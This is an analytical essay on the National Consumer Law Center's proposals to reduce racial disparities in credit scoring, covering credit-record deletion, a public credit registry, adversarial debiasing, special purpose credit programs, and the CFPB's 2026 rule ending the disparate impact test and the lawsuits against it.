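Eliminating risk-based pricing would have a different effect from a cap. If half of this lender's borrowers had a 5 percent chance of default and half a 20 percent chance, it would have to charge everyone 20 percent interest. The safer borrowers would pay nearly twice as much as before. Some would stop borrowing or go elsewhere, which would raise the average risk of the remaining borrowers and therefore the single rate.

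A 36 percent cap avoids that problem by leaving most price differences alone, but for the same reason it would not have helped the household with $300 in savings, whose loan cost 14 percent. The cap targets very expensive small loans, where NCLC worries most about debt traps. Being refused such a loan may sometimes be better for the borrower, though someone who needs the money to keep a car running and get to work might disagree.

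### Removing bad records after three years

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, most negative information can stay on a credit report for seven years, and a bankruptcy for ten. NCLC proposes cutting both limits to three years. It argues that one period of illness or unemployment should not make borrowing expensive for so long, and that there is "nothing special" about the current limits. The three-year limit is also arbitrary. In 2021 Wu asked for four years, or seven for bankruptcies, and noted that Sweden's limit is three.

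Deleting a record of missed payments makes a person look like people who never missed one, without changing how likely that person is to repay. Lenders then have to treat both groups as one pool. Suppose the same lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 have clean records and a 5 percent chance of default, and 100 have old missed payments and a 25 percent chance. If it can tell the groups apart, it has to charge the first 10.5 percent interest and the second 40 percent. Once the records are deleted, it expects 70 defaults and has to charge everyone 12.9 percent. On a $1,000 loan, people with clean records then pay about $24 more and people with deleted records pay $271 less.

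The losses from this trade are small and spread across many people, but those who pay more are not necessarily rich. They include Black borrowers who kept up their payments on low incomes, and a clean record may be the best evidence they can offer a lender.

In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, found that borrowing rose among people who now looked safer but fell among those who now looked riskier, for a total drop of 3.5 percent. Among people who had not defaulted, predicted risk rose most for the poor with short borrowing histories. Chile erased recent defaults as well as old ones, so a three-year limit would probably have smaller effects in both directions.

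Deletion can also affect employment. Friedberg and colleagues describe a study by Bos and colleagues of Swedish pawnshop borrowers, whose employment rose when default notices were deleted after three years. In a US study by Dobbie and colleagues, removing bankruptcy records after seven to ten years had no effect on employment. Records that old may no longer matter much to employers, in which case earlier deletion could have a larger effect. But the two studies also covered different countries and kinds of records.

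The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, objects to this general approach. Its *Credit Reporting Under Attack* (April 2026) argues that when reporting certain debts is prohibited, "credit scores may rise, but actual creditworthiness does not", and lenders may approve loans that people cannot repay. AFSA was discussing a failed CFPB proposal to keep unpaid medical debts off credit reports, but the point also applies to a three-year limit. It is mostly right, because a higher score does not itself give a borrower more money. However, a borrower who gets a lower rate because of a higher score will have smaller payments and may be somewhat more likely to keep up with them.

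In 2016 NCLC also proposed expanding "second chance" loans, which let people rebuild their credit histories after financial hardship. Community development financial institutions, which lend in areas that banks serve poorly, sometimes offer them. AFSA's objection largely does not apply to these loans, because borrowers raise their scores by making new payments while the old record stays visible. The 2024 revision does not include the loans among its proposed reforms.

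### A public credit registry

Last, NCLC proposes a public credit registry within the CFPB that would replace the private credit bureaus, or at least compete with them. In 2021, Wu's case for it was mainly about errors in credit reports. The bureaus answer to shareholders, and lenders and debt collectors pay them, so the people in their files have little power over them. She cited a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study that found confirmed errors in the reports of one consumer in five, and errors serious enough to affect the cost or availability of credit for one in 20. Some errors occur because a bureau may combine two people's records when only seven of the nine digits of their Social Security numbers match.

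Wu thought a public registry would have less reason to tolerate such mistakes and would respond to public pressure. She also wanted it to develop a score designed to reduce racial disparities. She said consumers should at least be able to choose between the registry and a private bureau, as a draft bill before the committee proposed.

Dan Quan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed a public credit bureau at the same hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *A Biased, Broken System* (2021). He objected that the government would hold a huge database of people's debts, payments, addresses and employers. He also argued that the bureau would be expensive to run. The CFPB had about 1,500 employees and a budget of about $600 million, while the smallest national credit bureau had more than 8,000 employees and spent over $2 billion a year. He expected a public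 bureau to drive out private investment and become a monopoly. Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, added that it would attract hackers and that politicians might use it to decide who gets credit.

The privacy and security objections are serious, but they apply to the present system too. Wu pointed out that the breach at Equifax had exposed the data of 148 million Americans, who had not chosen to be in its files. The risk of political control is harder to dismiss, because a registry inside the CFPB would depend on whoever ran the agency. Under the leadership that removed the effects test in 2026, the CFPB would be unlikely to support a score designed to reduce racial gaps.

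An optional registry has another problem, similar to the one Shepard describes for job applicants. If people with bad private records were the most likely to switch, lenders could treat switching as a warning sign. And a registry that corrected every error but scored people in the usual way would not address most of NCLC's complaint.

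## Proposals to change scoring and lending, and the dispute that followed

NCLC also wants to change the scores themselves. In 2016 it called this a "deeper but more difficult reform" and asked for research into whether adjusted scoring models could reduce racial gaps without making predictions less accurate. It accepted that the adjustments "might need to actively take race into account", and quoted Justice Harry Blackmun's view that there was no other way to get beyond racism. In the 2024 revision, NCLC is more confident and recommends a particular technique.

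### Two models with nearly the same default rate

Suppose a lender's current model approves 70 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, and 4.0 percent of the approved borrowers default. Its analysts try out variations, dropping some items from the credit file and changing the weight of others. One variation approves 69 percent of white applicants and 55 percent of Black applicants, with 4.1 percent defaulting. If 80,000 white and 20,000 Black people apply, the results are:

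| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 56,000 | 55,200 |
| Black applicants approved | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Loans repaid | 62,400 | 63,486 |
| Defaults | 2,600 | 2,714 |

The alternative produces 1,086 more repaid loans and 114 more defaults. The lender therefore makes more money with the alternative if a default costs it less than about 9.5 times what it earns on a repaid loan. For example, if it earns $600 on a repaid loan, it makes slightly more with the alternative when a default costs $5,000 and slightly less when a default costs $7,000.

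Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Under the old effects test, the lender could keep its current model if its business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. The lender in this example would point out that 4.1 percent is more than 4.0. Its opponents would answer that the word "reasonably" allows a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, especially when profits hardly change.

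Real comparisons are less certain. Using the current model, the lender rejected many of the people the alternative would approve, so it has never seen how they repay, and the 4.1 percent is partly an estimate. And if the analysts try hundreds of models and pick the one with the smallest gap, some of the improvement will be luck and will disappear with new applicants. Testing the chosen model on new data helps with this second problem, but it doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

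There may also be no good alternative. Scores sort people near the bottom of the range rather poorly, which suggests room for improvement. But the Federal Trade Commission's staff looked for an alternative in car insurance and did not find one.

### Adversarial debiasing

The technique that NCLC recommends in the 2024 revision is adversarial debiasing, which trains two models against each other. The scoring model predicts default from a credit file. A second model, the adversary, sees only the resulting score and tries to guess the borrower's race. If the adversary guesses well, the score must contain information about race, and the training process adjusts the scoring model to remove some of it. Formally, the scoring model minimizes

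*L*(default) − *λ* × *L*(race)

where *L*(default) is its own prediction error, *L*(race) is the adversary's error, and *λ* is a number that the lender chooses. The adversary meanwhile keeps adjusting to minimize *L*(race). With *λ* at zero, this is ordinary credit scoring. As *λ* rises, the scoring model gives up more accuracy to confuse the adversary. The lender needs data on race for the training, but not when it scores a new applicant.

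The earlier example of two groups shows how this can increase defaults. Of 1,000 people in each group, 200 in Group A and 600 in Group B scored 600, and everyone else scored 750. An adversary that guesses "B" for every 600 and "A" for every 750 is right 70 percent of the time. To reduce that to 50 percent, the scoring model has to give a 600 to equal numbers in each group. Suppose it moves 200 typical Group A members from 750 to 600 and 200 typical Group B members from 600 to 750. Among people with a 750, 5 percent of Group A then default, compared with 13 percent of Group B. A lender that approves only people with a 750 still makes 1,200 loans, but its defaults rise from 60 to 110.

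No technique can avoid this conflict entirely, because a score cannot be both calibrated and identically distributed in two groups that default at different rates. Some borrowers are harmed too. Of the 200 people in Group B who can now get a loan, 140 repay it and improve their credit records, while 60 default and end up with worse ones.

A lender can choose a low *λ*, which leaves scores far from equal across racial groups. It can also give the adversary data on who actually defaulted, so that training removes only the racial differences in scores among people with the same outcome. NCLC does not specify which version lenders should use or how much accuracy they should give up, and its case for the technique depends heavily on both.

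Debiased models also face a legal objection, because a lender may not use an applicant's race to decide on a loan. Such a model does not take race as an input, but its designers used race to build it, and it may rely on items in the credit file that are correlated with race. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the effects test, warns that lenders trying to avoid disparities may balance outcomes by race, which the agency considers constitutionally suspect. The new official commentary also forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies for race "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A model that uses correlated items to raise Black applicants' scores could fit that description.

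The defense is that every applicant faces the same formula, and that choosing the fairer of two accurate models gives no individual a preference. It is much stronger for the alternative in the first example than for a model trained with a high *λ*. The CFPB did not address the technique in its discussion of disparate impact. When lenders asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own policies, it declined to add guidance.

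### New kinds of data

In 2016, NCLC doubted that "Big Data" from people's everyday activities was accurate or relevant, and warned that using information about a borrower's social circle could itself have a disparate impact. But it thought such data might help if someone developed an accurate method "free of disparate impact".

Five years later, NCLC (2021) discussed the online lender Upstart in comments to federal regulators on artificial intelligence. Upstart used a model with more than 1,500 variables, including where borrowers had gone to college. In 2017 the CFPB gave the company a "no action letter", which reduced its risk of enforcement under ECOA. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test using invented applicants who were identical except for their college. Those from community colleges, historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving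 institutions got higher interest rates. The CFPB still renewed the letter that year. Upstart agreed to outside monitoring, adjusted how its model treated minority-serving institutions, and stopped using colleges' average admission test scores.

NCLC concluded that Upstart had failed to police its own technology and that the CFPB had relied too much on the company's tests. The experiment is good evidence that the college variable raised some borrowers' rates. It cannot show whether Black borrowers as a whole did worse than they would have with a conventional score, since Upstart said its model approved more of them. NCLC also pointed out that a traditional credit assessment could be the less discriminatory alternative to a newer model.

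Alternative data could help people who have no conventional credit score. According to the 2024 revision, about 15 percent of Black and Latino consumers have no credit history, compared with 9 percent of white and Asian consumers. Another 13 percent of Black and 12 percent of Latino consumers have files too thin or too old to score. NCLC says bank account data have "shown great promise" in reducing disparities, but that reporting rent payments can do great harm unless landlords report only on-time payments.

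In Americans for Financial Reform's *Statement for the Record* (2026), a coalition of consumer, labor and civil rights groups raises a similar objection to a House bill that it says would require the reporting of rent and utility payments. One missed utility bill could then damage a credit score for years. The concern is reasonable, since unpaid phone and utility bills already account for many of the serious delinquencies on young Black adults' credit records.

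NCLC mainly warns that no financial data will eliminate the gap, because the data will reflect the same unequal resources. Bank data could even hurt some of the people NCLC is most concerned about. The two households with the $2,000 repair bill had identical credit scores before their cars broke down, but a lender that could see their accounts would already have known which one had only $300, and might have charged it more from the start.

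### Special purpose credit programs

Special purpose credit programs change who can get a loan without changing the credit score. ECOA allows a lender to set up a program for a disadvantaged group and turn away people outside that group, which would otherwise be illegal discrimination. Government-authorized programs, nonprofits and for-profit lenders can all qualify. Both versions of *Past Imperfect* propose expanding these programs, and the 2016 report mentions small-business loans in particular.

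Until July 2026, a for-profit lender needed a written plan that identified the group and set the rules for lending to it. The group had to consist of people who would probably be refused or offered worse terms under the lender's usual standards. For example, a bank that normally requires a score of 680 might find that it rejects most Black business owners who apply. It could then offer loans to Black owners with scores of at least 640 and steady revenue.

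A white owner with a score of 640 and the same revenue would still be refused, which critics of the programs consider plain discrimination. NCLC answers that inequalities created by deliberate discrimination will not go away without equally deliberate remedies. A program based on low savings would avoid the critics' objection and reach the household with $300 whatever its race, but it would target the effects of past discrimination less precisely. The programs have probably been too small to affect the overall gap. One consumer group told the CFPB that few for-profit lenders had offered them until recently, and blamed regulators for not making clear that they were legal.

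### Who cites the report

Americans for Financial Reform sent its statement to a House subcommittee on April 16, 2026. Its first footnote cites the 2016 report, although the revision was by then two years old. The footnote supports the claim that credit scoring reproduces racial bias because Black and Latino consumers have lower incomes, fewer assets and more medical debt, among other disadvantages. The 2016 report discusses income and assets, but not medical debt. The statement cites Rice and Swesnik for the stronger claim that credit reporting may widen the wealth gap.

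NCLC also cites the report in its own submissions. A footnote in the 2021 comments slightly rewords the title and wrongly summarizes the report as finding that Black, Latino and Asian consumers all have lower scores than white consumers. The 2016 report groups Asian consumers with white consumers as having higher scores. NCLC's *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B* (2025), its comments on the CFPB's proposed rule, cites the report three times, combining the 2016 title with the 2024 date. It also incorporates the report by reference, which made the report part of the material before the agency.

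The credit bureaus' trade group, CDIA, has engaged with the report much less. It calls the revision a repackaging of old ideas, then summarizes the proposals, largely in NCLC's own words, without arguing against any of them.

### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB proposed its changes to Regulation B in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule as proposed on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21. Besides removing the effects test, it narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which still covers words and images but no longer covers practices such as where a lender puts its branches.

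The CFPB bases its case against the effects test mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Fair Housing Act also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this phrase refers to the consequences of an action rather than the motive, and therefore supports disparate impact claims. ECOA contains no such phrase. The 1977 effects test relied instead on reports by congressional committees, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB does not think such reports can make up for the missing words.

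NCLC replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote ECOA. NCLC also finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread ECOA for 50 years. Congress amended the law several times in that period, and in the 1990s it rejected two bills that would have limited disparate impact claims.

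Opponents of the rule have a better argument from *Inclusive Communities* itself. The Court also allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending, does not mention effects, and reads much like ECOA. The CFPB responds that this section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has nothing similar. The laws do differ in this way, but that may be a weak reason to interpret two such similar bans differently.

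The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed, without deciding, that ECOA allows them. Since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the CFPB's interpretation does not bind them.

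The two sides also disagree about artificial intelligence. The CFPB says disparate impact claims burden developers and could discourage models that would expand access to credit. NCLC thinks AI models make the effects test more necessary because borrowers can't see how the models work. NCLC has the stronger case here, because a model with 1,500 variables can produce a large disparity without anyone intending it, and the new rule covers neutral criteria only when someone has deliberately designed or used them as proxies.

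For ordinary credit scores, though, the rule changes less than one might expect from the dispute. NCLC told the CFPB that these scores were permissible under the effects test because they predict delinquency. It feared losing the requirement that any scoring tool with a disparate impact be predictive, and the incentive to look for less discriminatory alternatives. NCLC asked that, if the CFPB removed the test, it at least require every scoring tool to be statistically sound. The existing soundness requirement applies only to tools that consider age, and the CFPB did not extend it. Lenders still have reason to avoid models that don't work, since they lose money on bad loans, but they have much less reason to search for a model with a smaller racial gap.

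The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. They may still use age, religion, marital status or public assistance income, but must show that each borrower would otherwise have been refused credit because of that trait. The CFPB reasons that ECOA already forbids lenders to refuse people because of race, so nobody should need a racially defined program to get a loan. This overlooks the people NCLC is writing about. Lenders refuse them because of their low scores, which is legal even though past discrimination may have caused those scores.

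To support the stricter standard, the CFPB cites a congressional report saying that the programs were for consumers who "would effectively be denied credit". An industry commenter pointed out that the agency had dismissed the same kind of evidence when that evidence supported the effects test. The statute is stronger support for the CFPB, because it allows for-profit programs only if they meet standards set by the agency. The questions now in court include whether the power to set those standards lets the agency exclude race altogether.

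### What remains, and the lawsuits

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulation on such claims, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court decision that allows them. The act does not cover credit cards, car loans or most personal loans. For these, NCLC advises lawyers to use state law, and names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. In May 2026 Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects in housing. Borrowers can also still bring disparate impact claims under ECOA, but they would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread that law.

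For-profit lenders can still direct loans to people in particular neighborhoods or at particular income levels, if people of every race can apply and the criteria are not a disguised way of selecting by race. The new restrictions do not apply to programs run by nonprofits or authorized by law.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 to strike down the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB skipped a required review of its effects on small businesses and did not properly answer the comments, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it took effect on schedule.

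NCLC joined the litigation as counsel on October 29, 2026, when the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that their complaint challenges all three parts of the rule: the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and the limits on special purpose credit programs.
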